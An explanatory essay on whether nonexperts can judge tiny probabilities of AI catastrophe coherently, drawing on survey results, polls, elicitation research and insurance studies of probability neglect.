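# Can nonexperts reason coherently about tiny probabilities of AI catastrophe?

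## What would it mean to reason coherently about a tiny probability?

An AI catastrophe is an event, caused by artificial intelligence (AI), that kills a large share or all of humanity. Experts disagree about how likely such an event is, but many nonexperts still have to take a view. Voters do so when they choose between candidates, legislators when they write rules for AI companies, jurors when they decide whether a developer ran an unreasonable risk, and members of the public when a pollster asks them for a percentage. These people are all lay deciders, meaning people without training in risk analysis or AI who must judge or act on a risk. Psychologists, economists, legal scholars and health communication specialists have spent half a century studying how such people handle small probabilities, though mostly with hazards other than AI.

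The same small probability can look quite different in different formats. A risk of 0.1% is a risk of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 999 to 1 against. To convert a percentage to the 1-in-X format, divide 100 by the percentage (100 / 0.1 = 1,000). To convert that to odds, subtract one from X, since the event happens in one of every 1,000 cases and fails to happen in the other 999. Someone who accepts a 0.1% risk but refuses a 1-in-1,000 risk of the same harm has therefore contradicted themselves, and an observer can tell without knowing the true risk.

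That contradiction is a failure of coherence, which requires a person's probabilities to agree with each other and with the rules of probability. Calibration is a different standard, which requires stated probabilities to match how often the events happen. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated weather forecaster, for whom rain falls on 70% of the days that had a forecast of 0.7. Even a legislator with coherent, well-calibrated probabilities could vote as if those probabilities were different, for instance by spending more on the less likely of two disasters that are equally deadly and cost the same to prevent.

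*Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making* (Dunwoody, 2009) makes a similar three-way division between coherence, correspondence with the facts, and success in reaching one's goals. It discusses the psychologist Kenneth Hammond's claim that whether people are judged competent depends on which standard a researcher picks. Studies that score people on coherence tend to find them incompetent, while studies that score them on predicting real or simulated events tend to give more favorable results. People who ignore background frequencies in a word problem will use them in a game where they can learn from experience that doing so helps, but nobody gets that kind of practice with AI catastrophe.

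### The tests

The simplest test of coherence is whether people rate a specific event as no more likely than a broader event that includes it. Human extinction caused by AI, for example, cannot be more likely than human extinction from any cause. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus passed this test in March 2026. A revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that their mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

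People break this rule when they judge small probabilities of real-world events. In research from the early 1980s, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although the second event includes the first and adds an invasion. Students did the same with disasters, giving 2.2% to a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people and 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes such a flood. Different people saw the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Still,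 the pattern suggests caution about stories of AI catastrophe, because an added detail can make a story more convincing even though it cannot make the event more probable.

Tversky and Kahneman also report a more hopeful result in the same article. Given a die with four green faces and two red ones, 63% of 59 people preferred to bet on a sequence of six colours over a sequence of five, even though the longer sequence contained the shorter and so could win only if the shorter one did too. Tversky and Kahneman then showed 88 other students the correct argument for a similar pair of sequences alongside a tempting wrong one, and 76% picked the correct one. Most of these students could recognise the rule once it was spelled out, although a similar argument worked much less well in a problem about a woman's personality and job.

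The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes must also add up. Suppose someone gives 1% each to extinction by 2100 from AI, from a pandemic, from nuclear war and from everything else, counting each possible extinction under one main cause. That person is committed to 4% for extinction from any cause and 96% for no extinction. The usual argument for following this rule is that breaking it can lead a person to accept bets that together are certain to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of a person who assigns a probability of 0.51 to a claim and 0.51 to its opposite, and so will pay 51 cents for a one-dollar bet on each. The two bets cost $1.02 and return $1, whatever happens. The entry notes that philosophers still debate what this proves, and nobody could collect on a bet on human extinction. Still, the person's probabilities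 are mistaken whatever the facts turn out to be.

A coherent reasoner must also give equivalent answers to equivalent questions, even if the phrasing or number format differs. And they must not give an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, because extinction by 2100, for example, includes extinction by 2050. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri and colleagues (2023) apply the same rules to AI forecasters, with everyday examples. The number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall over time, so a forecast of it should not fall either.

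Many AI scenarios come in stages, where the chance that A and B both happen equals the chance of A multiplied by the chance of B given A. This rule is a fair way to test one person's coherence but a poor way to test a group's, because the group's medians need not obey it, as Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. Suppose three people put the chance that superintelligent AI arrives at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Each is coherent, with overall risks of 9%, 5% and 45%. The median of those risks is 9%, but multiplying the two group medians gives 25%.

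Coherence also comes in degrees, and small probabilities need a suitable measure of it. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by the profit that a clever bettor could guarantee against the forecaster. If one forecaster gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite, and another gives 0.89 and 0.01, both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. The second pair is more than five times as bad by the betting measure, because a small absolute error near zero can be a tenfold error. Similarly, someone who wavers between 0.1% and 0.001% has moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but their estimate has changed by a factor of 100.

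### From one year to a century

The rule about time has an exact form when the yearly risk is constant. If the chance of catastrophe in a year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point:

1 − (1 − p)^n

In an example from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty*, someone draws a marble seven times from a bag in which 10% of the marbles are red, putting it back each time. The chance of drawing at least one red marble is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. For AI, the relevant period might be the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100.

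| Risk each year | As a percentage | Odds against | Risk over 74 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 to 1 | about 7% (1 in 14) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,999 to 1 | about 0.7% (1 in 136) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 999,999 to 1 | about 0.007% (1 in 13,500) |

For risks this small, multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the right answer. 74 times 0.1% is 7.4%, and the true figure is 7.1%. With larger risks, multiplying overestimates the total. Seven draws at 10% would give 70%, but the true figure is 52%. A post on the political science site Good Authority calculates the annual risk implied by a 50% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. Dividing by ten gives 5% a year, but the correct figure is about 6.7%, a third higher. People find it hard to judge by intuition how risks accumulate in this way.

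The formula also applies to multiple AI systems. If each of 1,000 systems carried an independent risk of 1 in a million, the risk that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000. Independence is a strong assumption, since systems with similar training may share a flaw. In the extreme case where they all fail together or not at all, the risk from 1,000 systems is the same as the risk from one. Assuming a constant yearly risk is also a simplification. If the danger is concentrated in a few years of rapid progress, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of the separate chances of surviving each year.

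Whether a probability seems tiny depends on the period it covers. The 3 percentage points that Metaculus forecasters gave to AI by 2100 would come to roughly 1 in 2,400 a year if spread evenly, which sounds more remote than 3% by 2100. Some estimates are also not small to begin with. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who gave a probability that AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The outcome they were asked about is broader than an AI catastrophe because it includes people losing control of their future without dying. The question also had no end date, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk.

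Individual estimates vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, while Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Axios also noted that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilisation. Nonexperts can also give high estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a public event at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% to a question close to the researchers' one. Chatbots' answers hide this disagreement. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models and got a median of 10% with little spread, probably because the models repeat what people have already written. Whether the true risk is tiny is itself disputed, and the philosophical paper *Big Bang, Low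 Bar* (2023) fairly describes the published figures as a whole as "very far from tiny".

### Why coherence is the main check

Finding out who is well calibrated requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. No such record exists for an event that has never happened, and a catastrophe might leave nobody alive to check the forecasts. Beard and colleagues conclude that an expert's competence at predicting such catastrophes "cannot be calibrated", and every source on AI in their review relied on subjective opinion. Using a formal model doesn't guarantee a more reliable estimate. Beard and colleagues found two estimates of the risk of a pandemic starting from influenza research that used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

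In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the first forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

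These numbers depend heavily on the set-up. Narayanan and Kapoor spread the true probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, so that only one event in a hundred is rare, and they give the two forecasters different events. Suppose instead that both had to forecast the same 1,000 events, each with a true chance of one in a million. The forecaster who said 1% every time would expect about ten of them to happen and would almost certainly see none. So overestimates of rare events can be detected when there are thousands of similar rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give the example of asteroids, where astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. AI catastrophe has no comparable set of smaller cases that everyone accepts as relevant, and this seems a much better reason for doubt than the hundred million figure.

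Narayanan and Kapoor infer that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues the opposite, because risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities and doing nothing is also a choice. Either way, laypeople who make these decisions still have to judge the probabilities, and today anyone can check only whether their judgments are consistent with each other. Wright and colleagues reach the same conclusion about experts. When the events are far in the future and no outside standard exists, they write, "the only strategy is to ensure judgements are coherent."

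Coherence is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Wright and colleagues compare a coherent judge to a metre rule that is really 99 centimetres long, which gives the same wrong answer every time. An incoherent judge is more like an elastic ruler, which cannot be systematically right. Dunwoody borrows a simpler example from the psychologist Jonathan Baron, in which a person gives a coin a 0.90 chance of heads and a 0.10 chance of tails. The two probabilities add up to 1, as coherence requires, but they are wrong about the coin.

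Making probability judgments coherent does not seem to make them more accurate. In studies that Wright and colleagues review, combining people's simpler judgments by the rules of probability gave forecasts no better calibrated than the ones people made directly. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent language models were also more accurate, but that adjusting a model's answers to make them consistent did not improve its forecasts. Coherence seems to be more a sign of good judgment than a cause of it, so a failed coherence test is more informative than a passed one, which is only mildly reassuring.

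Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg observe in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. This is a particular problem for very small probabilities. Suppose a calculation puts the probability of some disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the probability of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake alone adds 1 in a million to the overall probability, a thousand times the calculated figure. Someone who accepts these figures and still reports 1 in a billion as their overall estimate is therefore incoherent.

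Doubt has a milder effect on large estimates. Someone who sees a 50% chance that the argument for a 10% risk is worthless is still left with a risk of at least 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, which makes any correction for that chance a guess. They are right, but leaving out the correction assumes that the chance is zero, which is also a guess.

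## What probability does the public give to AI catastrophe, and why does it depend on the question?

In a 2022 survey, people's estimates of the risk of human extinction depended heavily on how researchers asked for them. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated the risks from threats to humanity. It asked 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, for the percentage chance that humans would be extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, since the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if about 5,000 people or fewer were left.

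The institute then asked people from the same sample the questions in a different way. It first listed ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after seeing reference events | First answer divided by second |
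|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| AI risk as a share of total risk | 0.4 | 0.5 | |

In a world of about 8 billion people, a 2% risk of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a risk of 1 in 30 million means about 270. A legislator who took the first figure literally would treat AI as one of the most urgent problems in the world, but might rank it below ladder accidents if they used the second.

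In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, said he thought the drop should also worry people who rely on the tournament's own figures. The median superforecaster had put the probability of AI extinction at 0.38% and the median AI expert had put it at 3%, compared with the public's 2%. The institute had not tried the second method on either group.

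### What changed between the two questions

The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed the answer format and added the reference events at the same time. Respondents may also have taken a second request for the same number as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

The answer format could matter by itself, but it can't be the whole explanation. Percentages below 1% need decimals, which is why *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that counts of cases may be more useful for very low probabilities. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has to report a belief of 1 in 10,000 as either 0% or 1%. When the institute asked the graduates about AI extinction by 2030, also in percentages, their median was 0.001%. Many of them were evidently willing to write small decimals, but they stopped doing so for later dates, with medians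 of 1% for 2050 and 2% for 2100.

To separate the effect of the answer format from that of the reference events, a researcher would need at least four groups. Two would answer in percentages and two as 1 in X, and only one group in each pair would see reference events. It would also help to vary the events, because a list that stopped at the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, roughly 1 in 100 for Americans, might produce quite different answers from one that went down to 1 in 10 million. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

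The institute ran a smaller follow-up in which it removed the lowest probabilities from the list and asked again. Several people chose the lowest number left. Karger didn't say exactly how many did this and was unsure how to interpret it, suggesting that they might be badly miscalibrated or might "just be trying to tell you" that the risk is very low.

### What the respondents might have meant

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number a person has just seen. The institute showed people some very small numbers, and they answered with very small numbers. If anchoring is the reason, the percentage answers are also suspect, because most percentages people see in daily life lie between 1 and 99, and that range may be an anchor too. Anchoring doesn't explain everything, though. The list went up to 1 in 2, so a pull towards the list as a whole should have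 left the answers somewhere in its middle, but both medians were lower than a newborn's chance of becoming president.

That pattern fits better with people who wanted a number that meant "very unlikely". On a percentage scale they could choose 1% or 2%. On a list of rare events they could choose the bottom of the list, and if a researcher cuts off the bottom, the answer moves up. These respondents would have held the same belief throughout, and neither number would measure it. Karger gave a similar example involving Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By Karger's account, a New York Times journalist asked Khan for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan professed optimism, and when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, replied that it was more like 15%. Khan gave that number while wanting to sound unworried, whereas half of the people who filled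 in an X answered 1 in 30 million or less.

It's also possible that most respondents had no number in mind and made one up when the institute asked. Their other answers suggest this. Bridget Williams reports, in a summary written with the institute, that the graduates' median prediction for the year of human extinction was 2500. If extinction is as likely as not by then and the yearly risk is constant, the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 − 0.5^(78/478), or about 11%. That is about twice the 5% they gave when asked directly, and more than a million times the 1 in 15 million. A risk of 1 in 15 million over 78 years is about 1 in 1.2 billion per year, and a species that faced this risk every year would last more than a billion years on average.

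The graduates also predicted a median of 9 billion future births. About 130 million people are born each year, so at that rate the last of these births, and human extinction, would come in about 2092. Falling birth rates could delay that date, but not easily to 2500. Williams calls the figure too pessimistic even for extinction in 2500, and cites a population model in which at least 10 billion more people are born before 2200 even though women have only 1.2 children each. These are only group medians, and the institute didn't ask for reasons, but it is hard to fit all of these numbers into a single view of the future.

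Karger had hoped that reference events were helping people express what they already believed, since people often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. If so, the second set of answers would be better. The events may well have helped some respondents in this way. But the follow-up is evidence against taking the new numbers literally, because an answer that reflects a settled belief should not depend on where the list of reference events ends.

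### Coherent arbitrariness

AI's share of the total risk hardly moved, from 0.4 with the first method to 0.5 with the second, even though the estimates of both risks fell by a factor of several hundred thousand. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described a similar pattern in shopping in 2003. They asked business students whether they would buy various products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay for each. Students with numbers in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for a lesser one.

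Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec called this "coherent arbitrariness". The students had a sensible idea of which product was worth more, but little idea of what either was worth in dollars, so an irrelevant number could set the overall level of their answers. They then kept their other answers in line with that level. The graduates may have estimated the risk of extinction in the same way, judging that AI made up a large part of the danger without knowing how large the danger was.

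If this is right, a pollster would learn more by asking people to compare risks than by asking for a probability. But the evidence for a stable share is thin. It rests on two ratios of medians, and people who had just given a figure for extinction from all causes could produce a similar ratio by roughly halving it for AI.

How AI compares with other risks also depends on the question. The survey's median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% for both nuclear war and AI. But when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. Both results could be accurate, because someone who ranks AI just behind nuclear war will still pick nuclear war. A newspaper could therefore report either that people fear the two equally or that hardly anyone fears AI, depending on which result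 it used.

### The public's percentages

Two months later, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and used a statistical model to make the results representative of the country (Elsey and Moss, 2023, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*). The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% of people would say there was no chance.

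A reporter could truthfully write that the typical American puts the risk at 1%, 15% or 26%, depending on which average they use. The figures differ because a long tail of people gave high answers, which raise the mean a lot but don't change the most common answer. Elsey and Moss therefore recommend showing the whole distribution. They also warn that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what those percentages imply.

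The median in Rethink Priorities' poll is more than seven times the 2% in the institute's survey, although both groups of researchers asked for a percentage chance by the same date and recruited people through the online platform Prolific. The samples differed, since the institute surveyed graduates from more than one country. ChatGPT also came out between the two surveys, and Rethink Priorities showed its respondents a statement, signed by prominent AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who read that many experts take a risk seriously may well raise their own estimates, perhaps with good reason.

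Some of the high answers may not have been probabilities. In a 1999 article, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people who answer "50%" often mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea. They found fewer of these answers when people could mark a point on a printed scale than when they had to supply a number. In related research, answers of 50% helped raise American teenagers' average estimate of their chance of dying within the next year to nearly 20%, when the true figure was less than 0.1%.

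A few such answers can change an average a lot. Suppose that 80 people out of 100 believe the risk is 1%, and the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 10.8%, which nobody in the group believes. The median is still 1%, but it would jump to 50% if those with no idea became the majority. An average near 50%, like the one from the audience at Harvard, could come from convinced pessimists, people who had no idea, or a mixture of the two. Researchers can distinguish the two groups by asking everyone who answers 50% whether they mean an even chance or that they don't know.

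People's answers also depend on how the researcher divides up the possibilities. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people lean towards giving each outcome on a list an equal probability. They seem to start from an even split and then adjust it too little. Suppose a researcher asks what would cause human extinction if it happened. An even split gives AI 50% if the only options are "AI" and "something else", but 20% if the options are AI, nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change and "something else". Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible to it. Most people know little about how AI might cause a catastrophe, so the bias probably affects their answers especially strongly.

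### The polls of 2026

Most polls ask people to describe the risk in words instead of numbers. In September 2026, several such polls followed a series of public warnings about AI, including calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for slower development. The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico on September 13–15. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

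The headline figure in that poll was that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. This combines the answers "moderate", "significant" and "almost certain". If the only other answers were "very small" and "none", people choosing at random among the five would land in the worried group about 60% of the time. The respondents were not all choosing at random, since 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's. Even so, the size of a majority like this depends partly on how many worried answers the poll offers.

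Other pollsters asked how concerned people were. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. Someone can be very concerned about a threat they consider improbable, as parents are about kidnapping. The phrase "could potentially" makes it even easier to express concern about an unlikely outcome, because a 1-in-10,000 chance is enough to make something a potential threat.

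The polls also differ in what they ask people to imagine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could happen without anyone dying. When Quinnipiac University asked which was more worrying, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. Two people can therefore give the same answer about human survival while one imagines terrorists with an AI-designed virus and the other imagines a machine takeover. As reported, neither the Politico question nor the Quinnipiac one had an end date, so the answers cannot be compared with a forecast for 2100.

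These polls are more useful for tracking changes. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Even if nobody knows what probability "concerned" stands for, a 19-point rise among liberals and none among conservatives is good evidence that something changed among liberals. It could be their estimate of the risk, how much they think about it, or how acceptable it has become to say so.

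### Why words don't convert into probabilities

These answers can't reliably be translated into numbers, for instance by counting "moderate" as 10% and "significant" as 30%, because people attach very different numbers to the same words. *Probablement, Wahrscheinlich, Likely?* (2022) describes an early study in which Sherman Kent asked 23 intelligence officers what they understood by expressions common in their own reports, and got a range of numbers for the same expression. It also cites a comparison in which German accountants assigned significantly lower values than American accountants to the probability expressions in international accounting standards. Both groups were reading the vocabulary of their own field, so members of the public are unlikely to agree any better on what "significant risk" means in an online poll.

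Misunderstandings of this kind can have serious consequences. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recall that President Kennedy took "a fair chance" as a favourable description of the Bay of Pigs invasion's prospects, when its writer had meant that they were "not too good".

Words such as "significant" are also ambiguous because they can describe the harm as well as the probability. A doctor may call a 1% risk of death significant and a 1% risk of a headache negligible. Someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of destroying humanity and someone who thinks the chance is 40% could therefore both sensibly call the risk significant. "Almost certain" is clearer because it describes only probability. But the question was reportedly whether AI *could* destroy humanity, and a person may be almost certain that something could happen without expecting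 it to.

Two 2023 surveys by Rethink Priorities suggest that people use "not at all likely" for a wide range of probabilities. In April, 66% of Americans said that extinction from AI was "not at all likely" within ten years, and 46% said so for the next fifty years. In June, when a different sample had to give a percentage for the period to 2100, only about 13% chose zero and the median was 15%. If the people who chose "not at all likely" for the fifty-year period would also have given the lowest percentages, they used the phrase for everything from zero to more than 10% or so. The June question covered a longer period, 77 years, but that surely doesn't explain most of the gap. Reading "not at all likely" as zero, or as one in a million, would therefore have misrepresented the views of a large part of the public.

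### Eliciting very small probabilities

Nobody yet knows the best way to elicit very small probabilities from people. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, explains that people usually ignore very unlikely events but tend to overestimate the probability of one once someone asks about it. A pollster has to mention AI catastrophe to ask how likely people think it is, and mentioning it may change their answer.

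According to Morris, some advocates of caution argue that if forecasters can't reliably tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, governments should treat the smaller risk as if it were the larger one, which is a thousand times greater. Stan Pinsent, a reader, replied that people seldom think about probabilities as small as 0.000001%, so they're probably more likely to say 0.001% when they mean something smaller than to make the opposite mistake. If so, treating small stated risks as larger would add to an existing exaggeration. The graduates' percentages would fit Pinsent's view if their true beliefs were closer to 1 in 30 million, but nobody has established that.

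The institute planned to test whether skilled forecasters could judge tiny probabilities without contradicting themselves, and whether their judgments were accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. It was also trying a technique from the study of perception, in which people say only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning. Pinsent suggested first asking for the order of magnitude, for example whether the risk lies between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down. This would show people the tenfold steps without a list of rare accidents. Pinsent also proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. For example, someone who gave 1% to extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% to extinction from a natural pandemic would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological extinction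 risk to natural pandemics.

Karger demonstrated the use of a reference event in the Rodriguez and Harris interview. Rodriguez first guessed that a given American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than 1 in a million. Karger then mentioned that the chance of death by lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably killed more people than lightning and changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of about 1 in 50,000. The reference event raised the estimate here, so such events don't always push answers down. But this was one person answering one question, and Karger didn't know whether the technique helps on average.

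Researchers can study accuracy with questions like this because they can look up the answers. Pavel Atanasov, a forecasting researcher who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. After a few hundred people had participated, some methods were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, though Karger cautioned that this might not last. Atanasov and the institute do not appear to have published the results since. In the tournament's journal article, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge "limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve" with rare or unprecedented events.

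A method that works for bee stings may still fail for AI. Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because both kill a few people every year, and most adults have some sense of how often. AI extinction has no similar risk that people know as well, and the choice of comparisons can suggest an answer. Listing it with freak accidents or with common causes of death implies that it is about as likely as the other items on the list, and experts disagree about which group it resembles more.

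## When do people treat a small probability as zero?

People risk nothing when they give a pollster a percentage, so their answer is weak evidence of what they would do. Psychologists and economists have learned more from insurance, where people must decide whether to pay for protection against a rare loss. Some people round to zero, which means they treat a small probability as if the event could not happen.

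In laboratory studies, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones (*Preference for insuring against probable small losses*, 1977). Economists usually assume that people dislike risk, which implies the opposite. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 and a 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 both cost $10 on average, but people who dislike risk should be keener to insure against the $10,000 loss because it would be much harder to absorb. One possible explanation for the finding was that each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so losing $10,000 feels less than 100 times as bad as losing $100. The other was that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold.

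The studies were part of a larger project, led by the economist Howard Kunreuther, that included interviews with 2,000 homeowners in flood-prone areas and 1,000 in earthquake areas. Few people bought flood insurance, even though the US government subsidised it heavily. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that these homeowners weren't relying on the government to rescue them. Most expected no aid, and most appeared not to have thought about how they would recover. Both survey respondents and laboratory participants said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Slovic and colleagues found this understandable because people have "a finite reservoir of concern" and could not function if they worried about every remote threat.

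People also seemed to treat insurance as an investment, and insurance pays out more often when losses are common. People voting on AI policy don't have that motive, so they may be less ready to ignore a rare catastrophe than the insurance results suggest.

Later evidence is mixed. Browne and colleagues reported in 2015 that customers of a German insurer were more likely to insure against bicycle theft than against floods, even after allowing for the expected losses. But Theil repeated the 1977 experiment with the probabilities stated differently and got contrasting results. In a 2009 experiment by Laury and colleagues, people preferred to insure against the unlikely losses.

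### Two opposite groups

These conflicting results may arise partly because people split into two groups. In 1993, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey had people bid real money for insurance against a loss of $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) except at 1%. There the expected loss was 4 cents, and some people bid nothing while others bid far more than 4 cents. When the researchers raised the loss to $40, the same split appeared and lasted through 50 rounds. Fifty rounds may not have been enough practice, because a 1% risk has a 61% chance of never materialising in that time.

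As with poll answers, an average can hide this kind of split. Suppose 80 out of 100 people bid nothing for insurance against the $40 loss and the other 20 bid $2. The average bid is 40 cents, the same as the expected loss. A researcher who saw only the average would think people judged the risk perfectly, when four in five ignored it and the rest bid five times the expected loss. If half the people bid nothing and half bid $2, the average would be $1, and the researcher would think people moderately exaggerate small risks.

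Because of this split, an official who announces that a risk is small may help calm the people who bid $2, but gives the people who bid nothing another reason to ignore the risk.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found a similar division when stakes were large and probabilities very small. Many people would pay nothing for protection, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. But when the researchers multiplied an ambiguous probability by 1,000, people's offers hardly changed. How worried people were mattered much more to their offers than how likely they thought the loss was.

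This may be the insurance result most relevant to AI, because experts disagree so much that nonexperts have no exact probability to work with. If it carries over, raising an estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 might change few people's minds about how much to spend on prevention. But the losses in the experiment were financial, and people may not treat the end of humanity the same way.

It is still unclear why one person pays nothing and another pays too much. Robinson and Botzen (2019) wrote in *Determinants of Probability Neglect and Risk Attitudes for Disaster Risk* that little was known about this.

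### The threshold of concern

Kunreuther suggested in 1996 that each person has an unconscious threshold, p\*. If they think the probability of a risk is no higher than p\*, they treat it as zero and see no need for protection. Two people who agree that the chance of a flood is 1 in 1,000 could behave differently because one has a threshold of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 10,000.

In *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, Robinson and Botzen (2018) tried to find out where these thresholds lie. They asked 1,041 Dutch homeowners to imagine a house that could suffer €60,000 of flood damage, and to say what they would pay for full insurance at nine yearly flood probabilities, from 1 in 10,000 to 95%. They excluded 59 people who refused to pay anything even when a flood was almost certain, since a threshold for small risks can't explain that. Of the other 982, about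 80% would pay something at 1 in 10,000, another 13% started paying at 1 in 1,000, and the remaining 7% started only at higher probabilities.

So most of these homeowners had either no threshold or a very low one, which is hard to reconcile with how many homeowners go without flood insurance. One reason may be that the researchers counted any offer, however small, while a real policy has a fixed price. Another may be that nine questions about floods make floods hard to ignore, a problem Morris described with asking about rare events. A homeowner who would pay for flood insurance when asked may never think about floods otherwise.

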